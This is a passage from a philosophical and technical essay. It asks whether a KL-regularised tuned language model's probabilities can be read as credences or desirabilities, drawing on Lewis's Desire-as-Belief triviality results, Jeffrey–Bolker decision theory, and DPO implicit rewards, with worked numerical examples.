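Lewis's original target was the idea that the probability of "if A, then B" is the conditional probability of B given A, which Russell and Hawthorne call Stalnaker's Thesis. They show that half of Lewis's proof already leads to an unacceptable conclusion. After an agent learns not-B, the probability of B given A is 0, so "if A, then B" must also have probability 0. The conditional is therefore incompatible with not-B, so it implies B. But someone who learns that Andrew is happy if he is at the talk may still have no idea whether Andrew is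 happy.

The debates about conditionals and desire are closely parallel. In each, an attractive equation sets the credence in one proposition equal to a quantity that is conditional on another, but conditionalization can make the two sides unequal. The proposed solutions are also similar. Van Fraassen let the meaning of "if" depend on the speaker's credences, and Hájek and Pettit do the same for "good". People in both debates have also been tempted to restrict the equation to some probability functions. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, Lewis agreed that the equation for conditionals need hold only for functions that represent possible systems of belief, but answered that conditionalization leads from one such system to another.

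Another way to avoid triviality is to deny that conditionals express propositions. The counterpart for value would be that someone who calls A good expresses a high conditional credence in G given A, rather than a belief in some proposition Å. Russell and Hawthorne point out that denying truth values achieves little on its own, since the proofs rely on the laws of probability and not on the notion of truth. A defender would also have to explain why those laws don't govern people's confidence in statements about what is good.

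The debate over conditionals is a reason not to treat any of this as settled. In *Triviality Pursuit*, Hájek adds a new result against the thesis about conditionals but notes that the thesis has "enjoyed a number of resurrections". In *A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals*, Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2024) object that Hájek, in a 2011 proof, counts far too many changes of credence as rational updates. Their objection is close to Williams's doubt that an agent can learn just anything.

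Lewis's standard may also be too strict for a principle he proposed himself. The Principal Principle says roughly that an agent who knows the chance of something should have a credence equal to that chance. Nissan-Rozen (2013), in *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis*, shows that Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence doesn't preserve the principle, and argues that Lewis's reason for rejecting Desire-as-Belief therefore counts against the principle too. This doesn't amount to a defence of Desire-as-Belief. Its defenders would still need to explain when the equation between desire and belief is supposed to hold and why its later failure doesn't matter.

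### Can the conditional theses fail too?

The conditional theses also have a triviality result. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, proves that Desire by Necessity, or Desire-as-Expectation, can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. The patient in the table is a nontrivial case that satisfies the thesis, conditionalization and the averaging rule, so the result can't show that these are inconsistent. But to keep the thesis in nontrivial cases, a defender has to give up at least one of Nissan-Rozen's three other conditions.

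Principles that sound innocent can be very demanding here. Bradley and Stefánsson cite the same paper for its discussion of what they call the Principal Moral Principle, which says that the desirability of A, on the supposition that A is good to degree x, is x. Russell and Hawthorne examine a close relative, Exact Value, on which an agent who learns that the value of A is x should assign A the desirability x. Suppose you learn that there is $10 in Box A and $20 in Box B, and that you are getting both boxes. You are now certain of getting each box, so getting Box A and getting Box B are each exactly as desirable as a tautology, and therefore equally desirable. But Exact Value requires their desirabilities to differ. It therefore implies that you can't get both boxes, which is absurd.

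Broome's thesis avoids this difficulty because it assigns levels of goodness to whole worlds. A world in which you get both boxes has a single level, so each box need not keep its own value once you are sure of having both.

Bradley and Stefánsson face a different problem because they reject Invariance. They hold that when an agent learns A, the desirability of A changes to that of a tautology. But learning A doesn't change C(G1 given A), or the credence given A in any other level. If the levels are fixed propositions with fixed degrees, then V(A) can't change under Broome's formula. They conclude that the levels aren't fixed. They define each one by the agent's current desirabilities, so that "the world is good to degree x" picks out whichever worlds now have desirability x.

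On Jeffrey's scale, where a tautology has desirability 0, being treated and recovering initially has desirability 0.372 for the patient, and being treated without recovering has desirability −0.528. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.372 − 0.3 × 0.528, or 0.102. After the letter, the desirabilities are 0.27 and −0.63, and the weighted average is 0. The formula gives the right answer both times because the worlds in which the patient is treated and recovers have moved from level 0.372 to level 0.27.

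Bradley and Stefánsson argue that such shifts are independently plausible. Suppose you think it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won the next British election, and then hear their leader set out better policies than you feared. The proposition that they win hasn't changed, but it now has a higher level of goodness. The example doesn't establish the point, though, because the speech makes the better ways for the party to win more probable, and that alone raises the desirability of its winning, even if every world stays at its old level.

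The argument from Jeffrey's theory is better, but it depends on keeping the tautology's value fixed. On Schwarz's alternative scale, the tautology's value changes while the values of the worlds stay fixed, and Broome's formula holds before and after the letter with ordinary, unchanging propositions. Anyone who thinks there are objective facts about how good worlds are should prefer this scale, since it would be odd for a world to become less good because someone had learned that it was likely. Both scales rank the worlds the same way, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer the scale on which the worlds' values change.

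They also put the shifting levels to a more ambitious use. If "A is good to degree x" is a proposition in its own right, a graded version of Lewis's thesis would say that V(A) is the sum, over all degrees x, of x times the credence that A is good to degree x. This version would follow from Broome's thesis if the credence that A is good to degree x always equalled the credence, given A, that the world is good to degree x. Broome warned against assuming this equality, because of Lewis's theorem about conditionals.

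The warning holds for the patient's numbers if the meanings and the values of worlds stay fixed. The credence that the world is good to degree 0.9 given treatment is 0.7, the chance of recovery given treatment. This conditional credence will be 1 if the test shows that the patient will recover and 0 if it shows that they won't. A fixed proposition whose credence would match it after either result would need a credence of 0.52 now, not 0.7.

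Bradley and Stefánsson answer that Lewis's theorem applies only to propositions with fixed contents, whereas the content of "A is good to degree x" changes as the agent learns. This blocks the theorem, but it has the same drawback as indexical goodness, because the patient's opinions before and after the test are no longer about the same thing. It also leaves a gap in the graded thesis. The agent's current desirabilities determine how good each world is, and so which of the worlds where the patient is treated are good to degree 0.9. But the credence that treatment is good to that degree also depends on the worlds where the patient is untreated, and the desirabilities don't determine in which of those treatment would have been good to degree 0.9.

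## What is a tuned probability a probability of?

If tuning reaches its optimum, the tuned probability of a response is the probability that the reference model would give that response, given that it gives a good one. The 0.39 in the running example is therefore the credence in y3 given goodness. Desire by Necessity identifies the desirability of y3 with the credence in goodness given y3, which is 0.8. Calculating 0.8 from 0.39 requires the reference distribution as well as the tuned one.

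### The optimum of a penalised reward

Let q be any distribution over responses that training might produce, and let r(y) be the reward for response y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from P0 is the average, under q, of log(q(y)/P0(y)). Training with a penalty of strength β tries to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/P0(y)),

where Σ means a sum over all responses. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

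J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / [P0(y) exp(r(y)/β)]).

The products in square brackets don't usually add up to 1. Let Z be their total, and divide each product by it to get a proper distribution:

Q(y) = P0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(q) = β log Z − β × (the divergence of q from Q).

The first term is the same for every q. The divergence is zero when q and Q are identical and positive otherwise, so Q is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends thinking of tuning as an attempt to match the target distribution Q.

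The running example assumes β is 1 and the reward is the natural logarithm of the response's probability of being good. The rewards for y1, y2 and y3 are then −1.61, −0.69 and −0.22, and exponentiating them gives back 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum, 0.41, gives the tuned probabilities of 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39. This distribution scores −0.89 on the objective. The reference distribution itself scores −1.06, and always giving y3 scores −1.83, because the penalty for abandoning the other responses is larger than the extra reward.

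### Conditioning on a good response

Let G be the proposition that the response is good. The reference distribution covers only responses, but we can extend it to G by setting P0(G given y) equal to exp(r(y)/β), as long as this never exceeds 1. These probabilities can lie between 0 and 1 because the same words might satisfy one user and not another. The overall credence in G is P0(G) = 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.41, the same number as Z, so by Bayes' rule

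P0(y given G) = P0(y) × P0(G given y) / P0(G) = Q(y).

Suppose the reference model gives 100 responses in the expected proportions. Fifty are y1, of which 10 are good; 30 are y2, of which 15 are good; and 20 are y3, of which 16 are good. If we discard the bad ones, 41 remain, and 16 of these, or 39 percent, are y3. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) point out in *BRAIn* that one could sample from the target distribution this way, by rejecting responses until a good one turns up. Because that takes a lot of computation, they train a model to imitate the result.

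All 16 of the y3 responses that survive the filter are good, but when the tuned model imitates the filter by giving y3 39 percent of the time, only 80 percent of those responses are good. Tuning can change how often the model gives each response, but not how often a given response is good. This matters for the view of Korbak and colleagues that tuning is a kind of learning. An agent who conditionalized on G would be certain that the response was good, but only about 54 percent of the tuned model's responses are good. Q therefore matches such an agent's credences about responses, but it would be a mistake to attribute the agent's certainty of G to the tuned model as well.

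Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the credence that matters for desirability:

P0(G given y) = P0(G) × Q(y) / P0(y).

For y3 this is 0.41 × 0.39 / 0.20, or 0.80. If P0 serves as the credence function, this is the quantity that Desire by Necessity equates with desirability. The formula also works for propositions that cover several responses if their probabilities are added up first.

| Response given | P0 | Q | Q/P0 | Probability of being good |
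|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| y2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| y3 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| y1 or y2 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| y1, y2 or y3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |

The last column is always 0.41 times the ratio Q/P0, so it ranks propositions as the ratio does. Q alone ranks them differently, putting "y1 or y2" above y3, at 0.61 against 0.39, although a response known to be y1 or y2 has only a 0.31 chance of being good. Q does rank the three single responses correctly, but that depends on the reference probabilities. If these had been 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the tuned probabilities would have been about 0.34, 0.43 and 0.23, and the best response, y3, would have been the least probable.

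### Where the idea came from

These formulas predate their use with language models. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) introduces a variable that is true when an action is optimal, and sets its probability given the action equal to the exponential of the reward. Conditioning on this variable gives a distribution over actions, by the same calculation as above. Levine credits the framework to earlier work by Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart, and notes that the probability of optimality given an action is not a distribution over actions. In the running example, the probabilities of goodness add up to 1.5 rather than 1.

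According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who tuned language models largely rediscovered these results for themselves. Korbak and colleagues published their Bayesian interpretation in 2022. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the two distributions:

r(y) = β log(Q(y)/P0(y)) + β log Z.

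The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that people's choices between two responses follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one to the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. A developer can therefore tune a language model directly on people's choices, without training a separate reward model.

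### What the two distributions leave open

The cancellation is convenient for training, but it means that P0 and Q don't determine how likely any response is to be good. Suppose the probabilities of goodness were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their products with P0 would all be a tenth as large, and so would the total, so Q would be unchanged. Someone who knows both distributions can tell that y3 is four times as likely to be good as y1, but not whether y3's probability of being good is 0.8 or 0.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, the original figures can be multiplied by at most 1.25, which gives 0.25, 0.625 and 1. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) uses this maximum scaling by subtracting the largest reward from every reward, so that the best action is certain to be optimal.

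Multiplying the probabilities of goodness by a common factor adds a constant to every reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimum if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. This amount can vary between prompts, so comparisons between prompts are unsafe. A response whose probability doubles in tuning may be a reliable answer to an easy question or a poor answer to a hard one, where the alternatives were even worse. Desire by Necessity needs P0(G) for each prompt, which has to come from another source, such as raters who mark a sample of the reference model's responses as good or bad.

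A developer can also define "good" in advance. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, count a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference response can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Their reward is the logarithm of the probability of that preference. With β at 1, the tuned distribution is then the reference model's distribution conditional on G, where G is the proposition that people would prefer the response to the stock refusal.

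Ordinary rewards don't have this meaning. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that people would prefer to the reference response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With β at 1 and a standard Bradley–Terry reward, tuning multiplies the second response's probability by a factor about ten times as large as the first's. With their reward, the factor is only about 1.01 times as large. The ten is a ratio of the odds of beating the reference response, 999 to 1 against 99 to 1. It can't be a ratio of the probabilities, because ten times 0.99 is more than 1. One can still define a G from the standard reward, but it is a more demanding proposition than "people would prefer this to the reference response", and it may have no name.

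The meaning of G also depends on β. If the developer keeps the rewards in the running example but halves β, each probability of goodness has to be squared, giving 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. The tuned probability of y3 rises from 0.39 to 0.57, although y3 is no better than before. The new G can be read as the claim that two independent judges would both call the response good. A stricter standard of goodness therefore has the same effect on Q as a weaker penalty, and we can't tell from Q which one the developer chose.

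Some developers tune in several rounds, replacing the reference model with the latest tuned model each time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, in theory, k rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. Two rounds in the running example do take y3 to 0.57. Anyone who uses the ratio has to know which model served as the reference, because the ratio of the final distribution to the original one measures goodness by the stricter standard, while its ratio to the second round's reference measures it by the ordinary one. The equivalence didn't hold perfectly in the paper's experiments, where resetting the reference model produced significantly better responses by the true standard than lowering β did.

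### Once the response is known

The ratio Q/P0 and the credence in G given a response rank propositions the same way, but they change differently when someone learns what the response is. Suppose a user learns first that the response is not y1 and then that it is y3, and conditionalizes both distributions each time.

| | Before | After "not y1" | After "y3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0(y3) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
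| Q(y3) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Q(y3)/P0(y3) | 1.95 | 1.29 | 1 |
| P0(G) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| P0(G given y3) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The ratio falls to 1 because every distribution gives probability 1 to something certain. News value should behave this way if the value of a tautology stays fixed, as Bradley and Stefánsson think it should. Before the user knows anything, news of y3 nearly doubles the credence that the response is good, and by the end it adds nothing. The credence in G given y3 stays at 0.80 throughout, so it satisfies Invariance. The same two distributions therefore give both scales in Schwarz's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but here one converts between them by dividing by P0(G) rather than by moving the zero.

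The ratio obeys Jeffrey's averaging rule, since dividing every desirability by 0.41 divides their average by 0.41 too, but the implicit reward does not, because it is a logarithm. Given that the response is y1 or y2, y1 has probability 0.625 and y2 has 0.375. The average of their ratios with these weights is 0.76, as the rule requires. But the logarithm of 0.76 is −0.27, whereas the average of the logarithms is −0.37. With β at 1, these would be two different implicit rewards for one proposition. So if a proposition covers many responses, such as all the ways of wording one answer, the correct procedure is to add their probabilities under each distribution, divide one total by the other, and take a logarithm last, if at all.

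### How far real training departs from the optimum

All this assumes that training maximises the penalised objective and that the model can represent the result. If developers leave out the penalty, no value of β connects Q to P0. Even with the penalty, common algorithms optimise substitutes that only approximate the objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes this but does not pursue it.

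One source of error is the penalty, which developers estimate from samples because calculating it exactly would mean summing over every possible response. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined two common estimators, each of which can be added either to the reward or to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Only one of the four combinations changes the model, on average, in the way the objective requires. Adding the simpler estimator to the loss has no effect on average, so developers who do this should expect roughly the same results as with no penalty, whatever value of β they set. The combination popularised by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Dymetman calls the dominant algorithm for tuning models on automatically checked answers, trained stably in their experiments but doesn't optimise the intended objective either. *What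 is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the distributions on which GRPO settles and finds that they don't have the form of a reference distribution multiplied by an exponentiated reward.

Another departure from the optimum affects the ratio Q/P0 more directly. At the optimum, two responses with equal rewards have equal ratios. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that real training disproportionately strengthens the correct responses that the model already favoured, and gives a theoretical explanation. The ratio then partly measures how common a response was before tuning, even though dividing by P0 was supposed to remove that influence.

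Dymetman shows how severe this problem can be when a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference distribution given a correct answer, so G means "correct". Dymetman tested this with sequences of three tokens drawn from 0, 1 and 2, counting a sequence as correct if its first and last tokens matched. The reference model was right about 35 percent of the time. The tuned model was restricted so that its choice of the third token could depend on the second but not on the first. With β at 0.2, it put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. The other six correct sequences had almost none, though together they should have had about 49 percent. With β at 0.1, the sequence 0, 0, 0 alone had 97 percent, and 0, 1, 0, which is also correct, had 0.5 percent.

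The handicap was only part of the cause, since a model able to represent the right distribution also collapsed when β was small. Raising β is only a partial cure. In *ARMOR* (2026), a larger β sharply reduced the divergence between the tuned and reference models in the direction that the penalty measures. The divergence in the other direction, which is large when the tuned model has stopped giving some of the reference model's responses, fell much more slowly. Changing the distribution that training aims at is more promising. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) filters the wrong answers out of the reference distribution and trains the model toward the result, using measures of divergence that can reward covering all of it. On a theorem-proving benchmark, this method covered more of the problems than any earlier one.

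Even when training misses the optimum, Q is still P0 conditional on some proposition, provided that the ratio Q/P0 has an upper limit. We can define a proposition G* whose probability given each response is proportional to Q/P0, and Q is then P0 conditional on G*. Dymetman's collapsed model gives the reference model's distribution conditional on a G* that is much more probable given 0, 0, 0 than given other correct answers. This G* isn't correctness, or any kind of goodness that the developer had in mind. Only evidence about the training and its results can show that G* is close to goodness in a particular case.

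Some of that evidence is encouraging. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares models that developers have already tuned with their untuned versions, such as Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-9B-Base. It scores the steps of AI agents using the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for each token to the untuned model's. The paper reports that these scores are reliable when summed over a step, though the ratio no longer gives the exact reward when an agent's environment is unpredictable. Levine had described a related difficulty. A gambler who ended up rich quite likely made a reckless bet, so an agent that chose its actions by conditioning on success would take reckless bets.

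For very rare tokens, a tiny change in probability can produce an enormous ratio. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) deals with this by multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. That makes the scores usable, but they then depend again on how common a token is, so they no longer measure how likely the token is to be good.

Rare responses also provide the clearest evidence that the ratio and the tuned probability carry different information. Razin and colleagues tuned a model directly on comparisons between two routes through a network of points, using the method Rafailov and colleagues proposed. In each pair, only the correct route visited every point exactly once and returned to the start. On networks the model had not seen, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route 99.3 percent of the time, but the model produced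 no correct routes when asked to generate its own. The implicit reward compares only how much tuning changed the probabilities of the two routes, so it can be higher for the correct one even when the model will almost certainly produce neither.

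## Can one number be both the probability and the desirability of a response?

On the simplest double reading of a tuned distribution, Q(A) is both the probability and the desirability of A. This can't hold for every proposition, because the probability that one of two mutually exclusive propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities, while the desirability of that disjunction is a weighted average of their desirabilities.

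### Adding and averaging

Take the proposition that the response is y1 or y2. Its probability is 0.24 + 0.37 = 0.61. By the averaging rule, its desirability must lie between 0.24 and 0.37. Given that the response is one of these two, y1 has probability of about 0.4 and y2 about 0.6, so the desirability is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.37, or about 0.32. If V(A) equalled Q(A) for every A, the desirability would also have to be 0.61.

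The same thing happens with any mutually exclusive A and B. Let their probabilities be a and b. The equation gives "A or B" a desirability of a + b, but the averaging rule gives it (a² + b²)/(a + b). These are equal only if 2ab = 0, which means that at least one of the two has probability zero. So the equation can hold throughout only if a single response has all the probability. Training on reward alone would, in theory, produce such a distribution whenever one response scored highest. That response would have probability 1 and desirability 1, with no other possible response to compare it with.

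Rescaling the probabilities doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states averaging as a condition on preferences, without numbers: a proposition can't be better than all the ways it could come true, or worse than all of them. But "y1 or y2" is more probable than y1 and more probable than y2. If desirability rose with probability in any way, "y1 or y2" would be better than both, which the condition rules out. Someone could reject the condition, but it is weaker than its counterpart in Savage's theory. It is even compatible with the Allais preferences, a well-known pattern of choices between gambles that Savage's theory forbids.

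Q carries information about goodness, which makes it tempting to read Q as both probability and desirability. Q(A) is the share of the reference model's good responses that fall under A, and shares add up. Desirability behaves like a rate, the proportion of the responses under A that are good. The proposition "y1 or y2" has a larger share than y3 (0.61 against 0.39) but a lower rate (0.31 against 0.80). Similarly, a large country can account for more of the world's income than a small one although its people are poorer.

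### Restricting the equation to single responses

A defender of the equation might give it up for sets of responses and keep it for single ones. This is consistent because Jeffrey's theory allows an agent to assign any values to the most specific possibilities, and the averaging rule then determines the desirability of everything else. The table shows the result when Q supplies both the values and the weights.

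| Response given | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| y2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| y3 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| y1 or y2 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| y1 or y3 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| y2 or y3 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| y1, y2 or y3 | 1 | 0.35 |

The last row is the tautology, with probability 1 and desirability 0.35. This desirability is the sum of the squares of the three probabilities, which is also the chance that two independent responses to the prompt would be the same. It therefore measures how predictable the model is. If a model had 1,000 equally probable responses, the tautology's desirability would be 0.001, even if every response were excellent.

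The restricted equation can also make bad news count as good. It gives y2 a desirability of 0.37, slightly higher than that of the tautology. But y2 has only a 0.5 chance of being good, and the tuned model's responses are good about 54 percent of the time, so anyone who wants a good response should be slightly disappointed to get y2.

None of this depends on Lewis's proofs. Lewis's thesis equates the desirability of A with the credence in a different proposition, Å, and the two can match until the agent learns something. The simple double reading is the special case in which Å is A itself, which would make things good exactly when they are true. It fails even at a single moment, with no need for a separate proposition about goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson's objection that both of Lewis's arguments assume some form of Invariance does not apply here, because the agent learns nothing. Doubts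 about what an agent could learn, or about whether "good" keeps its meaning, are also irrelevant.

This result is narrow. No one in the philosophical debate thought that people want things to the degree that they expect them, and the patient's most probable outcome was nearly the worst one. The failure of V(A) = Q(A) also doesn't count against Lewis's thesis within a tuned model, because the probability of "y3 is good" need not be 0.39.

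### Splitting an answer into paraphrases

The restricted equation also has a practical problem, because its results depend on what counts as a single response. Suppose the model can word answer y3 in two ways, each with probability 0.195. The answer's probability is still 0.39. But if the equation applies to each wording, each has a desirability of 0.195, and so does the answer, whose desirability is their average. Having two wordings therefore lowers the answer's desirability from 0.39 to 0.195, below y1's 0.24.

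Researchers encountered this problem when they used language models to answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) pointed out that strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for a limited amount of probability, so a correct option can lose because the model also gives probability to synonyms that aren't on the list. It proposed correcting each option's score for how likely the option already was in the context of the task. Dividing Q by P0 is a similar correction.

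*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from synonyms can't change which option wins if the unlisted strings have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the listed options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the unlisted strings share the remaining 0.25, which is less than the gap of 0.3, so the first option wins. But its probability of 0.5 could still be far too low as a credence in that answer.

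Wording can greatly change the probability a model assigns to an answer. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, gave a small untuned model a question about ecological relationships whose correct answer was "parasite-host". The model gave that answer a probability of about 1.5 percent, less than it gave the wrong answer "mutualism", but gave "parasitism" about 61 percent. The researchers also trained models from scratch on the same texts in English and in Spanish. On easy science questions, the English model scored 5.3 points higher than the Spanish one when they compared the probabilities of the listed options. A correction like the one Holtzman and colleagues proposed reduced the gap only to 4.4 points. The gap disappeared when the models wrote their own answers.

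Large models show the same sensitivity. Janeiro and colleagues tested four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters and found that scores rose by 5 to 9 points when they replaced only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase. Only one of the four, GPT-OSS-120B, was instruction-tuned, so this is limited evidence about tuned models.

The argument from splitting allows for paraphrases that differ in meaning, because it doesn't assume that they are equally probable. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases, such as "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box", are rarely strictly equivalent, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities. Wording can also affect quality. When Janeiro and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand, they found one that turned a pair of terms into a long clause, although the question had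 asked for two terms. But however unevenly a model divides an answer's probability among its wordings, each gets only part of the total, and it would be a strange coincidence if the sizes of the parts matched the small differences in quality.

If the number is a credence, the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer should be added. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count together. They estimated these sums by drawing 50 responses to each question. Untuned models that answered without first reasoning step by step were well calibrated: answers with a probability of about 70 percent were right about 70 percent of the time. Many tuned models were not, and most of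 those were overconfident. In one family, the version tuned directly on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the untuned version and one that had only learned to imitate example responses did better.

Adding the desirabilities of different wordings is wrong. If every wording of "Paris" is equally welcome, the news that the model will give one of them is exactly as welcome as the news that it will give any particular one. Janeiro and colleagues use a third operation, scoring each option by its most probable wording, because they want to find out whether the model has learned the fact in any form. That suits their purpose, but the resulting scores don't add up as credences do or average as desirabilities do.

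Tuning can come close to the one case in which the simple equation holds. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten responses to each of 790 questions from a tuned model and grouped them by meaning. For 40 percent of the questions, all ten fell into one group. On a subset of the questions, this happened 28.5 percent of the time for the tuned version of Qwen3-14B and 1 percent for the untuned version, although some other tuned models hardly showed the effect. When one meaning has nearly all the probability, V(A) = Q(A) can be nearly true of meanings, with both sides close to 1. But Liu found that models also repeat wrong answers this way, so a probability near 1 doesn't show that the answer is good. The equation can still fail for individual strings, because tuning can leave much of the uncertainty over the next token. In a comparison of training stages, a model tuned on preferences kept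 about 66 percent of the untuned model's uncertainty.

In theory, the ratio Q/P0 avoids the problem of splitting. If both models divide y3 equally between two wordings, each wording goes from 0.10 to 0.195, so its ratio is 1.95, the same as for the whole answer. In practice, wording still matters. Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the same preferences. One kind computes the reward from the model's internal representation of the response, and the other defines it implicitly by the ratio. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the implicit kind usually ranked them less accurately than the other, though it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

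### Averaging logarithms

The implicit reward, β times the logarithm of Q/P0, does not satisfy the averaging rule that Q/P0 satisfies. In the running example, with β at 1, adding log P0(G), or −0.89, to the implicit rewards of y1, y2 and y3 gives the original rewards of −1.61, −0.69 and −0.22. With the same constant added, the log ratio for "y1 or y2" is −1.16, but Jeffrey's average of the two rewards, with the reference model's weights, is −1.27. No constant shift can remove this difference, because the logarithm of an average is greater than the average of the logarithms unless the numbers are all equal.

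The figure of −1.16 is the value of the pair y1 and y2 to a developer who can tune the model only within that pair. If the developer starts from the reference model's split of 0.625 to 0.375, the best split is 0.4 to 0.6, as in Q. Its average reward is −1.06, and subtracting the 0.10 penalty for moving away from the reference split leaves −1.16. Without tuning, the average reward is −1.27 and there is no penalty. In general, the log ratio of a set is its value to someone who can still tune the model within it, whereas Jeffrey's desirability is its value to someone who has to take whichever response comes.

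If we define the desirability of each single response as its log ratio and use Jeffrey's average for sets, we still rank single responses correctly, but we add an aversion to risk that isn't part of wanting a good response. For example, if y1, y2 and y3 have chances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of being good, an agent who cares only about getting a good response is indifferent between y2 and a fair coin toss between y1 and y3, since the chance of a good response is 0.5 either way. With log ratios as desirabilities, y2 is worth −0.69 and the toss about −0.92. An agent with these desirabilities would prefer even a response with a 0.45 chance of being good, worth −0.80, to the toss.

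The difference also matters to anyone who scores an answer by sampling several wordings and averaging their implicit rewards. If the wordings have unequal rewards, the average tends to be too low when the samples come from the reference model and too high when they come from the tuned model, just as −1.27 and −1.06 lie on either side of −1.16.

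## Could the tuned distribution be the credence behind the same preferences?

Q could still be the credence function in a pair of credence and desirability functions, even though it can't be both the probability and the desirability of every proposition about the response. The running example has so far paired P0 with V, the probability that a response is good. This pair determines a set of preferences, since an agent would rather learn A than B whenever V(A) is higher than V(B). In Jeffrey's theory, other pairs determine the same preferences, and one of those pairs has Q as its credence function.

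### Many pairs, one ranking

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how much preferences reveal about the beliefs and desires behind them. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses a theorem that any preference ranking satisfying certain axioms comes from some credence function and some desirability function that obey Jeffrey's averaging rule. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the axioms. The least obvious one, impartiality, concerns a test, based on preferences, of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B exclude each other and are equally desirable, and a third proposition, C, excludes both and is better. If A is less probable than B, "A or C" gives more weight to C, so the agent prefers it to "B or C". An agent who is indifferent between the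 two disjunctions must therefore think A and B equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whichever C one uses. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk that shares its title with Jeffrey's book, called the axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

A second theorem describes what the preferences leave open. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

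P'(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V'(A) = (aV(A) + b) ÷ (cV(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is positive, which keeps better propositions above worse ones.
- cV(A) + d is positive for every A in the ranking, so no credence is zero or negative.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is the tautology, so that T keeps a credence of 1.

This is Broome's statement of the theorem, which Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* calls "Bolker's Equivalence Theorem". Joyce's *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000) gives a version with the zero and unit of desirability already fixed. Setting the tautology's desirability to zero makes b = 0 and d = 1, so the new credence is P(A) × (1 + cV(A)). The two statements agree, and Joyce's makes clear that fixing the desirability scale does not fix the credences, because c can still vary.

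V' obeys the averaging rule because, like V, it is a ratio of two additive quantities. P is additive over exclusive propositions, and so is P multiplied by V. Any fixed linear combination of the two is therefore additive as well. P' is one such combination, and P' multiplied by V' is another.

The theorem also shows that no other pairs represent the same preferences, provided every proposition divides into smaller ones, for example according to how a coin lands. A ranking of the bare propositions about three responses allows even more pairs, since there are only seven such propositions to compare.

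### Q and its partner

Now let P be P0 and set d to 0. The third condition makes c equal to 1/V(T), or 1/0.41, and so

P'(A) = P0(A) × V(A) / 0.41.

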